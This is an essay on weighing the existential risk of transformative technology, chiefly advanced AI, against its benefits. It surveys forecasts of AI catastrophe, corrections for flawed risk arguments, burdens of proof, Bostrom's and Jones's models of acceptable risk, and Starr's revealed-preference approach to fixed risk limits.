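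One objection is that only a species that survived could study its own survival, so ours might be luck. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this with models of how long a species takes to become able to investigate its past. If that ability arrives in a single chance step, the bounds rise by no more than a factor of about two, because a species that developed it despite a high extinction rate would usually have done so quickly and would see only a short record of survival. The bias is severe only if the ability almost never arrives within about 200,000 years, which they find implausible.

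Even at the upper bound of one in 87,000 a year, the risk of natural extinction is only about 0.1% over a century. A technology that protected people only from natural extinction could therefore offset a one-off extinction risk of at most about 0.1%. The bound doesn't cover disasters that the species survived or dangers that our ancestors never faced. The same method is of little use for nuclear war, because even if the risk were 2.9% a year, there would be about a 10% chance of getting through eighty years without a war.

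### Forecasting the dangers people make

For these dangers, researchers mostly have to rely on judgement. The best-known estimates are in *The Precipice* (2020), where the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in six. He put the risk from natural causes at one in 10,000, from nuclear war at one in 1,000, from engineered pandemics at one in 30 and from AI at one in ten. He warned that any of these figures could easily be three times too high or too low.

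In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for subject experts and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events. *Artificial General Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Human Risk Perception* (Mandel, 2023) reports that the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 0.074% from nuclear weapons and 0.38% from AI. Nuclear experts put the nuclear risk at 0.55%, and AI experts put the AI risk at 3%. The superforecasters thought lesser catastrophes much more likely, giving a 9% chance that some disaster would kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years, with nuclear war the largest contributor at 4%.

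The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the newest results, from a May and June 2026 survey about catastrophes of the same size. If AI progress is slow, the median expert gives a 2% chance that AI will cause one by 2100. If AI can match or surpass the best humans by 2030, the median estimate is 10%, and 15% for a catastrophe from any cause.

These answers allow a rough test of the comparative standard. In the slow scenario, the median expert attributes about 30% of the total risk to AI. If the risk from AI is 2%, the total is about 7%. Non-AI risk is then about 5% in both scenarios, so the experts don't seem to expect fast AI progress to make wars and pandemics much less likely. By their figures, fast progress roughly doubles total risk. Combining medians like this is crude, and the slow scenario still includes a good deal of AI. But anyone who defends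 rapid AI development by claiming it will lower catastrophic risk disagrees with these forecasts.

The forecasters' record doesn't show whom to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* looked at the 38 of the 2022 tournament's 172 questions that already had answers. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. The experts, who also worry more about AI, came closer on that question, but over all 38 the two groups were about equally accurate, and a person's accuracy had no significant correlation with their view of long-term risk.

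### What AI researchers and their critics think

AI researchers' estimates of catastrophic risk vary widely. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, with the middle 90% of answers running from 0% to 70%. Kauk then put the same question to 241 language models, which mostly answered close to 10%. Their agreement is weak evidence of the actual risk, since they had probably learned from published surveys of this kind. The models referred to polls, experts or forecasters in 18% of their explanations.

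In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, responded that he thought there was a more than 10% chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years. Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at Britain's AI Security Institute, put the chance at about 50% and called for a pause in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026). *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) notes that Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave a 70% chance within three years, but only if there were no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

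These three figures measure different things. Hubinger's covers a decade, and Irving's has no clear end date. Williams's assumes no regulation, so it doesn't apply to a government deciding what to do after regulating AI. Definitions of catastrophe vary even more. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about the next five years, assuming no new safety measures. The experts gave a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities alone, but the study counted a million deaths or $100 billion of damage as catastrophic. The forecasting survey required more than 800 million deaths, and its experts gave AI only a 1% chance of causing that by 2030, even with rapid progress.

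Estimates also differ for reasons besides wording. In another project, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 people who disagreed about AI worked through the question together. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%.

The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks such estimates are mostly worthless. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, quotes him calling them "moods with decimal points", and in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) calls most of the doom scenarios "preposterous". *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) similarly objects that a figure like Hubinger's sounds scientific without having data behind it. Irving partly agrees, since he claims no precision for his 50% and uses it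 to show that several basic disputes about AI remain unresolved. But when Pinker calls a scenario preposterous, he is judging its probability to be very low even though he gives no number, and nobody has the data to establish that either.

Sceptics can also point to a long history of false alarms. Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, recalls warnings after the First World War that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, and the political scientist Hans Morgenthau's claim in 1979 that the world was moving inevitably towards nuclear war. This history is a good reason to distrust confident predictions of disaster, but it is weaker evidence that the risk was always small, because a 10% danger usually passes without harm and nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of extinction.

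### How the spread changes the answer

Suppose that the technology cuts background risk by three quarters, as in the invented example, but that nobody is sure of the background or transition risk. Total risk over the century would be:

| Background risk | Without the technology | With a 0.5% transition risk | With a 5% transition risk | With a 20% transition risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% a year | 2.0% | 1.0% | 5.5% | 20.4% |
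| 0.2% a year | 18.1% | 5.4% | 9.6% | 23.9% |
| 0.5% a year | 39.4% | 12.2% | 16.2% | 29.4% |

If the background risk is 0.02% a year instead of 0.2%, the same technology almost triples total risk instead of nearly halving it. Total risk would rise even if the technology removed the background risk completely, because the 5% transition risk alone is more than the 2% that people would face without the technology. The superforecasters' estimate of 9% by 2100 is about 0.12% a year, which falls between the first two rows. Published estimates of the risk from AI cover all three columns.

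The technology's protective effect is also uncertain. If it did not reduce background risk at all, launching in the original example would carry a total risk of about 22% instead of 10%. Launching would be worse than refusing if the chance of this were more than about two in three.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

Sometimes an expert offers a calculation instead of a guess, and the answer is reassuringly small. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why such a figure can be far too low even if the expert is careful and honest. A calculation gives the probability of a catastrophe *assuming that the argument is sound*. To get the probability that matters, we have to allow for the chance that it isn't:

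P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Here X is the catastrophe, A means that the argument is sound, and the vertical bar means "given that". Suppose a report argues convincingly that the risk is one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is seriously flawed, in which case the risk is one in a thousand. The first part of the sum is just under one in a billion. The second part is a thousandth of a thousandth, or one in a million. The overall risk is therefore about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

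One in a thousand is probably too low an estimate of the chance that the report is flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They suggest separately checking the general theory, the model that applies it to the case, and the calculation. For an asteroid, these would be the theory of gravity, a description of where the asteroid and planets are, and the arithmetic. If we were 99.9% sure of the theory, 99% sure of the model and 99.9% sure of the arithmetic, the chance of a flaw somewhere would be about 1.2%. The risk in the example would then be about one in 80,000. The arithmetic can go wrong even when the stakes are high. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another expected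 metric ones.

The possibility of error pushes very low risk estimates up, because there is very little room below one in a billion and a great deal above it. By the same reasoning, it pushes very high estimates down. An estimate in the middle of the range could just as easily be too high as too low. It is still possible to establish that a technology is safe, because a second argument may hold even if the first is flawed. If two arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and their flaws are independent, the chance that both fail is one in a million.

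The chance that a risk estimate is flawed matters most when a developer claims that a technology is almost perfectly safe. It affects a 5% estimate much less. If that estimate had a one-in-ten chance of being flawed, and the risk in that case were 20%, the corrected figure would be 6.5%.

### Which way do the estimates lean?

A developer that wants permission to launch benefits from a low estimate of the transition risk and a high estimate of the background risk, which is one reason to be wary of companies' own risk reports. Saeri and colleagues found a related problem. Their experts considered AI developers and governments most responsible for the dangers, but thought users and the public were most vulnerable to them.

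High estimates can have causes other than evidence. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, noted that the latest warnings came when AI companies were about to sell shares to the public, and a company may look more valuable if people believe its product is powerful enough to end the world. People who think AI may kill everyone are also more likely to become safety researchers, so we should expect safety researchers to give higher estimates than other equally well-informed people.

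A different error arises because the two risks share causes. Benthall points out that when people describe how AI might end humanity, the direct cause of death is often an engineered virus or a nuclear weapon. A forecaster asked about pandemics may include the ones that AI would help to create. If that forecast goes into the baseline, the comparison will credit the technology with reducing a danger that wouldn't exist without it. Suppose that half of the 0.2% annual background risk in the invented example depends on the technology. The true risk without the technology is then 0.1% a year, or 9.5% over the century. Total risk with the technology is still 9.6%, so its whole advantage disappears.

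Forecasters disagree about how common such overlap is. In the 2026 survey, some found it hard to imagine a catastrophe in which AI played no part, while others thought war and disease were substantial dangers on their own. Benthall adds that if a deadly virus is possible, people might eventually design it without AI. In that case, AI makes the danger arrive sooner, and only the extra risk from its earlier arrival should be counted as a risk of AI.

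We also measure familiar dangers better than new ones. Astronomers can count asteroids, but as Mandel observes, there are no similar past cases from which to estimate how often a superintelligence would turn against people. Regulators can go wrong by treating a danger that nobody can measure as zero, or by treating the worst imaginable outcome as the likely one.

### A safety margin

One response is to accept a technology only if it would lower total risk even if the transition risk were some multiple of the best estimate. In the invented example, doubling the transition risk to 10% gives a total of about 14%, which is still below the 18% baseline. Tripling it gives about 19%, so the technology fails the test.

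The best argument for a margin is that selection makes even unbiased estimates misleading. If a regulator assesses a hundred technologies and approves every one that looks slightly safer than the baseline, some will pass only because the regulator happened to underestimate their risk. As a group, the approved technologies will be more dangerous than they looked. For the same reason, the technologies it narrowly rejects will be safer than they looked, so a margin prevents some bad launches but causes some bad refusals. That is worthwhile if a refusal is easier to correct. A regulator that wrongly refuses the technology in the example can approve it next year, after people have faced an extra 0.15% of background risk, but it can't reverse a catastrophe.

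### A burden of proof

Another response is to make the developer show that total risk will fall. When evidence is scarce, the choice of who bears the burden of proof can decide the outcome. A technology that nobody can test will always go ahead if critics have to prove that it is dangerous, and never if the developer has to prove that it is safe.

The loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 shows what can happen when critics bear the burden of proof. The night before the launch, the engineer Roger Boisjoly and his colleagues warned that cold weather could make the seals in the booster rockets fail. Boisjoly later complained that the engineers had been expected to prove that the launch was unsafe, when normally they had to prove that it was safe. They couldn't prove it was unsafe, the launch went ahead, and all seven people on board died. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares this with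 the treatment of warnings about AI. Putting the burden on developers also makes sense because they know the most about the technology, can pay for research, and would otherwise benefit from not investigating the risks.

A strict burden of proof could become a ban. Mandel warns that an overly cautious civilisation could block a technology it needs to survive. A more reasonable burden would require the developer to pay for independent estimates and show that the technology lowers total risk across most of the plausible range, without having to rule out every way of being wrong.

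### Expected value anyway

The third response is to use the best probabilities available, however poor. Its supporters argue that refusing the technology is not neutral, because it also relies on a guess about the risks. *Big Bang, Low Bar* makes this point about risk management in general, arguing that people have to work with rough and contested figures if doing nothing is one of the options. The mathematician Timothy Gowers reasons this way about AI safety research. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), he admits that he doesn't know how worried to be, but calculates that lowering the chance of extinction by 0.1% would save more than eight million lives on average.

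Suppose we think the background risk is equally likely to be 0.02% or 0.2% a year. The average total risk over the century is about 10% without the technology and 7.6% with it, so expected value favours launching. There is an even chance that launching would raise the total risk, but it would add only 3.5 percentage points if the background risk is 0.02%, compared with the 8.5 points it would remove if the background risk is 0.2%.

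Expected value can favor waiting. If ten years of research could reveal the true background risk, and the technology went ahead only if the higher figure was right, the average total risk would fall to about 6.5%. That is better than launching now, even if the technology became no safer during the wait. But Irving expects the main disagreements about AI to last until it is too late to change course. If he is right, waiting for the answer gains much less, and any case for a pause has to depend on making AI safer.

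### The dismal theorem

In a 2009 paper about climate change, the economist Martin Weitzman found a case in which expected value seems to break down. He argued that we can never learn much about the most extreme outcomes from limited data, because they are too rare to appear in it. Their probabilities may therefore shrink slowly as the outcomes get worse, which statisticians call a "fat tail".

Suppose that each further halving of people's consumption is half as likely as the one before. Poorer people value extra consumption more, and with γ at 1.5, the standard estimate used in the growth model, each halving makes an extra unit nearly three times as valuable. Each halving then adds about 1.4 times as much to the expected value of an extra unit as the previous one did, so the expected value has no limit. This is Weitzman's "dismal theorem". Taken literally, it means that people today should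 give up almost anything to provide a little more consumption in a ruined future. If each halving were ten times less likely than the one before, each would add less than the last and the expected value would be finite.

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the theorem holds only if the tail is fat enough and the value of an extra unit of consumption grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. Someone with those preferences would give up almost everything they had to remove even a minute chance of ruin, and societies don't behave like that about asteroids. Weitzman accepted that a limit on the loss makes the total finite, but pointed out that the answer then depends heavily on where the limit is.

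Nordhaus's criticism of the infinite result seems right, though Weitzman's warning about limits still stands. The theorem is even less useful for deciding about a transformative technology, because launching and refusing both carry some chance of ruin. If both expected losses are infinite, the theorem can't be used to tell which is larger. *Big Bang, Low Bar* considers a similar worry, that giving weight to tiny probabilities of huge disasters could rule out almost anything. It answers that the probabilities people claim for AI are far from tiny. Even a 1% chance of extinction means more than 80 million expected deaths, whether it comes from launching the technology or from refusing it.

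## How much risk can large benefits justify?

Under the balancing standard, large enough benefits, such as cures for disease or greater wealth, can justify a technology that raises total risk. The two main attempts to calculate how large the benefits must be both concern advanced AI. Nick Bostrom measures the benefits in years of life and their quality, while the economist Charles Jones also counts what people consume.

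### Launch now or never

Critics of AI development sometimes compare it to Russian roulette. Bostrom prefers his comparison with heart surgery, because the patient will die without the operation, whereas the roulette player would be fine without the game. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks that superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing if all went well. His simplest model compares launching it immediately with never launching it, and counts only people alive today. It uses five quantities:

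- x is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once
- m₀ is a person's chance of dying each year without superintelligence
- m₁ is the same chance after a successful launch
- q₀ is the quality of a year of life without superintelligence
- q₁ is the quality of a year of life after a successful launch

Someone with a constant chance m of dying each year can expect to live another 1/m years. Without superintelligence, people can therefore expect q₀/m₀ quality-adjusted years, and with it they can expect (1 − x) × q₁/m₁. The launch gives them more if

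x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀)

People alive today have about 40 years left on average, so m₀ is 1/40, or 2.5% a year. If medicine could keep everyone's chance of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, about 0.07% a year, they could expect to live another 1,400 years. If quality of life stayed the same, the cut-off would be 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If life expectancy rose only from 40 years to 60, the cut-off would be 33%, or 67% if those 60 years were also twice as good.

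These figures are break-even points. At a risk of 96%, people would have a 4% chance of 1,400 years, which averages 56 years, more than the 40 they would otherwise have, but everyone would probably die at once. Bostrom does not offer 97% as a risk that society should accept, although he labels a table of such cut-offs "Acceptable AI-risk", which is easy to misread. The 97% figure does not account for the option of launching later, and he states that his analysis does not support any particular policy on its own.

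### Waiting for a better surgeon

When Bostrom allows for delay, the risk worth taking falls sharply. His basic timing model works like the risk-only rule for when to launch, except that waiting now also costs the lives of people who die of ordinary causes. If safety work reduces the risk at a rate of r a year, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

If safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, this is about 19%. The invented technology's risk starts at 5%, so if it also brought lives of 1,400 years, the best choice under the model would be to launch it immediately. Under the risk-only rule, the best choice was to wait 12 years. Bostrom's model leads to an earlier launch because ordinary deaths, at 2.5% a year, far outnumber the expected deaths from background catastrophes.

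For a launch that would start with a 50% risk, his formula gives these results:

| Yearly cut in the risk | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 5% | 9 years | 32% |
| 10% | 9 years | 19% |
| 50% | 4 years | 3% |
| 90% | Under 2 years | 1% |

A long wait isn't worthwhile if safety work reduces the risk quickly, because a shorter wait is enough, or very slowly, because waiting achieves too little. In the model, launching immediately can be the best choice even at a 95% risk, but only if safety work cuts the risk by less than about 0.06% a year.

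Bostrom then adds discounting, which means giving less weight to years further in the future. With a 50% starting risk and 10% yearly progress, a discount rate of 3% lengthens the best wait from about 9 years to 11, because the centuries of extra life count for less. But if life after the launch would be twice as good, the wait drops to about 7 years, since people who discount the future also want the better life sooner. However good that life would be, an immediate launch is never the best choice at these rates of progress and discounting if the risk is above about 34%, because waiting improves the chance of reaching it.

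Extra years may also be worth less to someone who already expects many. Few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. Bostrom uses health economics estimates which imply that doubling a life makes it only about 1.7 times as valuable. This lowers the cut-off in the now-or-never rule only from 97% to 93%, or from 33% to 26% in the more modest case. Someone who thought that life beyond about seventy added little would want to wait much longer. Bostrom rejects that view, arguing that it confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it.

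The pace of safety work may also change. Before superintelligence exists, researchers can study only weaker systems. Afterward, they can test the real one and use it in their research, so Bostrom expects the risk to fall very quickly for some weeks or months, quickly for about another year, and then more slowly. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to pause for a few months or years once the system exists. In some, it is also best to speed up beforehand to reach that stage sooner, a combination he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

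This advice assumes that developers can safely hold the finished system before launching it. In Bostrom's model, the AI catastrophe can happen only at launch. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) treats training a stronger model as dangerous in itself, because nobody yet knows its properties. If that danger is large, rushing to build the system could reduce safety by more than the pause would increase it.

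Adjusting the launch date to the results of safety tests can work better than waiting a fixed time. Bostrom supposes that the initial risk is equally likely to be any of seven values between 1% and 99%, and that developers run a test each time safety work has cut the risk by another 20%. The system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk. By the first test, the average risk is 40%. A pass lowers the estimate to about 24%, and a failure raises it to about 64%. In this model, developers should launch sooner after a run of passes and later after failures. Such tests are too crude to distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one, and they help only if developers are willing to act on the results.

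Bostrom warns that, in practice, a pause might come too early to be useful or push the work towards less careful developers. A temporary pause could also become permanent, and by his calculations, existing people would then lose most of what they stood to gain.

### What is extra wealth worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), a planner decides how long to use an AI that makes the economy grow by 10% a year but brings a 1% chance of human extinction each year. Jones estimates that Americans value a year of life at about six times what they consume in a year. A 1% chance of extinction is therefore as bad as losing 6% of consumption, and the planner should accept it for 10% growth. As people get richer, though, life becomes more valuable compared with extra consumption, and the planner should stop when a year of life is worth ten years' consumption. If the chance of extinction were 2% a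 year, it would be as bad as losing 12% of consumption from the start, and the planner should never use the AI.

How long the planner uses the AI depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare. The planner then uses the AI for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer but carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before. The planner then stops after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and the accumulated risk of extinction is 4%.

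The difference is so large because welfare has a ceiling when γ is above 1. With γ at 2, if death scores 0 and a year of life for the average American today scores 6, no amount of wealth can raise the score above 7. Even infinite wealth would therefore make life only a sixth better, which isn't worth a large chance of dying.

Jones's second model replaces the yearly danger with a one-off risk of extinction. It compares an economy that grows by 2% a year, where 1% of people die each year, with what AI might bring. The highest risk worth accepting is:

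| γ | 10% growth | Infinite wealth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite wealth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 5% | 7% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 2% | 3% | 27% | 27% |

With γ at 1.5, the figure that Trammell and Aschenbrenner used, Jones's formula gives a limit of about 17% for infinite wealth alone.

Longer lives raise the limit because an extra year of life doesn't lose its value the way an extra car does. On Jones's assumptions, halving the death rate makes the future worth about a third more, even if nobody gets richer. A 25% chance of losing everything would exactly cancel that gain, so longer lives account for most of the 27% to 30% in the table. Unless γ is close to 1, then, the case for accepting a large risk depends mainly on medicine.

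### Paying to reduce the risk

A risk that is worth taking may still be worth reducing first. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that society will develop AI and calculates how much society should spend to make it safer. American policymakers typically value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP when facing a death risk of about 0.3%.

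The best amount to spend depends on how well the spending works. In the main version of the model, AI brings a 1% extinction risk over the next decade, and safety spending could remove at most half of it. Spending a whole year's GDP would achieve half of that reduction. Jones finds that society should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which would lower the risk to 0.67%. That calculation gives no weight to future generations, and counting as many future people as are alive today raises the recommended spending to 29.5% of GDP.

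These are startling amounts, and the assumptions behind them are guesses. When Jones ran ten million simulations with different assumptions, the best share of GDP to spend averaged 8.1%, but it was zero in a third of them, because the risk was very small or the spending barely reduced it.

Gan reports risk and benefits separately to avoid putting a price on risk. In Gan's scenario, developing AI at full speed brings a 75% chance of catastrophe. A company could instead devote all its computing power to safety research at first and then follow its original development path. That path would have taken half the company's computing power, but because this power doubles every six months, the path would take only an eighth after a year's delay, leaving more for safety research. If safety research is just productive enough for one version of this plan to meet Gan's limits on danger and delay, the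 chance of catastrophe falls to 8%. Customers lose all the value of the company's AI services over the first two years, but only 13% over five years.

A defender of full speed who accepted these figures would have to justify the 75% risk by arguing that the benefits lost through caution were worth the extra 67 percentage points of risk, not by pointing to everything AI will do for people.

### Are future generations missing?

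Bostrom's calculation leaves out everyone who doesn't exist yet, which is its most obvious gap. His 2003 essay *Astronomical Waste* counted possible future people equally and reached a very different conclusion. It argued that the universe could support so many lives that any delay in settling it wastes a great many of them. But the stars will last for billions of years, so a delay loses only a tiny part of the possible future, whereas extinction loses all of it. Bostrom calculated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

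By that calculation, a year's delay loses about a billionth of the future's value. If delay did no other harm and safety work cut a 5% launch risk by 10% a year, the best wait would be about 150 years. If the technology also removed 0.15 percentage points of background existential risk a year, the best wait would again be about 12 years. Counting future people therefore removes most of the case for launching immediately, but it doesn't justify endless delay.

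In Jones's model, giving more weight to the future can lower or raise the acceptable risk, depending on whether AI extends lives. If AI brings infinite wealth but no extra years of life, the acceptable risk falls from 7% to 3% with γ at 2. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%, because every later generation lives longer too. Jones gives the example of a world where the same number of people are born each year. Doubling their lifespan eventually doubles the number alive, so a planner who adds up everyone's welfare would accept a 50% chance of extinction to achieve it.

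That argument assumes that refusing AI today means giving up longer lives permanently. If people could have them later with less risk, future generations would lose very little from the delay. Jones accepts that waiting may be best while the risk can still be lowered. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extended the model to include pauses. After correcting an error in 2025, Houlden found that some pausing was best in certain cases.

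In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects to how Bostrom limits his analysis to existing people. He calls Bostrom's statement of this limit a "deniability clause" and argues that it lets Bostrom disown reckless conclusions as mere results of a calculation, while politicians and AI executives may still act on them.

Bostrom replied to similar criticism online. He wrote that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, but that it may be part of a more plausible view, and that philosophers often work out what a theory implies without endorsing it. He conceded that people might well quote the paper carelessly. His defence of the method is fair, but the paper states some of its conclusions without the assumption they depend on. For example, it states that surgery is the appropriate comparison, which is true only if the interests of existing patients are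 all that matter.

### What do existing people want?

Even people alive today may want more than a long and pleasant life for themselves. They may want their children to have children, or humanity to survive. Häggström suspects that the average person would find it bizarre to be asked what chance of dying in an AI apocalypse they would accept in order to live to 1,000.

Bostrom does consider people's concern for others. An old person who would gain from an early launch may prefer to wait for the sake of a grandchild, while a young person may want to hurry for the sake of a dying parent. He thinks these wishes roughly cancel out. That may be true of concern for living relatives, but the wish for humanity to continue has no opposite wish to balance it.

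The online critics and Bostrom disagreed about how strong that wish is. Bostrom pointed out that governments spend far more on the current population than on distant generations, and often leave their successors in debt. A critic answered that governments also plan to contain nuclear waste for centuries, and that caring less about future people is very different from not minding extinction. The critic is right about that difference, and a model could give human survival some weight without valuing every possible future person as much as a living one. Suppose existing people valued humanity's survival after their deaths as much as another 40 years of their own lives. They would then have the equivalent of 80 years without superintelligence, and the cut-off in the 60-year case would fall from 33% to 20%.

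Häggström also thinks that launching superintelligence would require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. This is a separate requirement, because people might have a right to be asked even if the launch would serve their interests.

### Are the benefits any more certain than the risk?

Bostrom's 97% cut-off assumes that everyone who survives the launch gets the longer life. If a successful launch has only a 10% chance of raising life expectancy to 1,400 years and otherwise leaves it at 40, the cut-off falls to 77%. It falls to 25% if the chance of the longer life is 1%, and to about 3% if the chance is one in a thousand. Because the possible gain is so large, the cut-off stays high under moderate doubt about the longer life and becomes low only when the doubt is serious.

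Jones observes that the AI most likely to transform living standards is also the AI most likely to threaten human existence. A sceptic who thinks that AI will never be powerful enough to cure ageing therefore has less reason to fear that it will kill everyone. Likewise, a developer who promises a cure for ageing cannot consistently dismiss extinction as science fiction. However, AI that can kill people may be much easier to build than AI that can keep them young.

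Superintelligence could also have results worse than death. One of Bostrom's online critics suggested that whoever controlled it might enslave everyone else. Medicine that greatly extended life could also prolong suffering. If a failed launch led to 1,400 years as bad as ordinary life is good, the cut-off for acceptable risk would drop from 97% to 49%.

### Could narrower technology cure us instead?

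Medical research might extend life without superintelligence, perhaps with the help of specialised AI that poses less danger. If it raised life expectancy to 200 years, Bostrom's now-or-never cut-off would fall only to 86%, because 1,400 years is still much longer. But if safety work cut the risk by 10% a year, the best risk level for launching would fall from about 19% to 4%, because people who expected to live for two centuries would have more time to wait.

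Bostrom accepts that a breakthrough against ageing could make it best to launch superintelligence considerably later, even if people did not have the treatment yet. If they were confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, they might prefer to launch in 50 years' time, since most of them could expect to be alive to see it.

A critic complained that Bostrom models safety progress in great detail but never estimates how likely a breakthrough on ageing is without superintelligence. Bostrom replied that progress on ageing had been slow and that expensive treatments might not reach enough people to make a global difference. His reply gives reason to doubt that medicine alone will solve the problem soon, but it doesn't justify leaving the possibility out of the main calculation. For anyone who wants AI mainly for its medical benefits, comparing superintelligence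 with narrower research is more useful than comparing it with nothing.

### Risking extinction for the sake of happy machines

Häggström worries about leaving future beings out of the calculation, but Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, sees danger in including them. In *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026), he criticises total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the most total well-being, whoever or whatever has it. On this view, if AI systems could be conscious and could turn resources into happiness more efficiently than people, they should get almost everything. Hendrycks fears that supporters of this view inside AI companies might risk human extinction to bring about such a future.

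The reasoning would have the same form as Bostrom's now-or-never rule, with the happiness of machines in place of longer human lives. If a future under human control had a value of 100 and a future full of contented AIs had a value of 1,000, a total utilitarian would accept up to a 90% chance of losing everything for a chance at the second. Someone who counted only existing people would see no benefit in the machines' happiness and reject the gamble.

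Bostrom's definition of existential risk covers all intelligent life that began on Earth, so a future in which happy AIs replaced humanity might not count as an existential catastrophe. Total existential risk could then fall while the risk of human extinction rose.

The essay's evidence about AI companies is weaker than its philosophical point. It lists staff with links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, but acknowledges that perhaps none of them endorse extinction. It also cites a researcher's estimate that about 10% of AI professionals would be comfortable with AI replacing humanity because they think it would be morally superior. Total utilitarians have also been among the strongest opponents of taking extinction risks, for the reasons in *Astronomical Waste*.

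Hendrycks prefers Eigenism, which gives more weight to the well-being of those with whom a person is more closely connected. This view avoids endorsing the replacement of humanity, but critics objected that it might also excuse caring less about people of another race or nationality. They added that an unwelcome conclusion doesn't refute an impartial theory, since slave owners would have found impartiality unwelcome too. That is a fair warning against trusting every intuition, but even with the dispute about impartiality unsettled, a company's staff shouldn't risk everyone else's lives because an impartial theory favors it.

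### When balancing and comparing risks disagree

Bostrom's now-or-never rule can justify a technology that makes catastrophe more likely. Suppose the invented technology still had a 5% transition risk but did not reduce background risk. Total risk over the century would rise from 18% to 22%, so the technology would fail the comparative standard. But if it also raised life expectancy from 40 years to 60, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%, and the technology would easily pass the balancing standard.

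The same rule can reject a technology that makes catastrophe less likely. Suppose worldwide surveillance cut background risk from 0.2% to 0.05% a year and carried no transition risk. Total risk over the century would fall from 18% to 5%. If the background catastrophes would kill everyone, a person's chance of dying would fall from 2.5% to 2.35% a year, and their life expectancy would rise from 40 years to about 42.5. But if being watched made each year of life 10% worse, those 42.5 years would be worth only about 38 of today's, so existing people would be better off with the higher risk.

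Counting future generations could reverse that second conclusion, because they would also benefit from humanity's survival. But it could confirm the conclusion if the surveillance never ended, because they would have to live under it too.

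## How do regulators set a fixed limit, and does it make sense?

A government that distrusts calculations of benefit can set a limit on risk that applies however large the benefit. To choose that limit, regulators have usually started from a comparison with the risks people already live with.

### Inferring a limit from behaviour

In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr, in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*, argued that society finds an acceptable balance between a technology's benefits and its deaths by trial, error and correction. If so, accident records should show where the balance lies. Starr compared the death rates from activities such as driving, flying and using electricity with estimates of what each was worth to people. He drew three tentative conclusions:

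- People accept risks they choose for themselves that are about 1,000 times as high as the risks they accept from others.
- The risk people accept rises with roughly the third power of the benefit, so they will bear eight times the risk for twice the benefit.
- People seem to use the risk of dying from disease as a yardstick for other risks.

Otway and Cohen (1975) reanalyzed Starr's data in *Revealed Preferences* and got different results. Starr had found that miners' accident rates rose with about the third power of their wages. But miners would earn something even if the work were safe. When Otway and Cohen subtracted $2 an hour for the work itself, risk rose in proportion to the remaining pay. For activities that people choose, risk rose with the 1.8 power of the benefit instead of the third power. For risks imposed by others, the power was about six, but that curve rested on only three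 data points. The two curves also crossed, so the gap between them was not a constant factor of 1,000.

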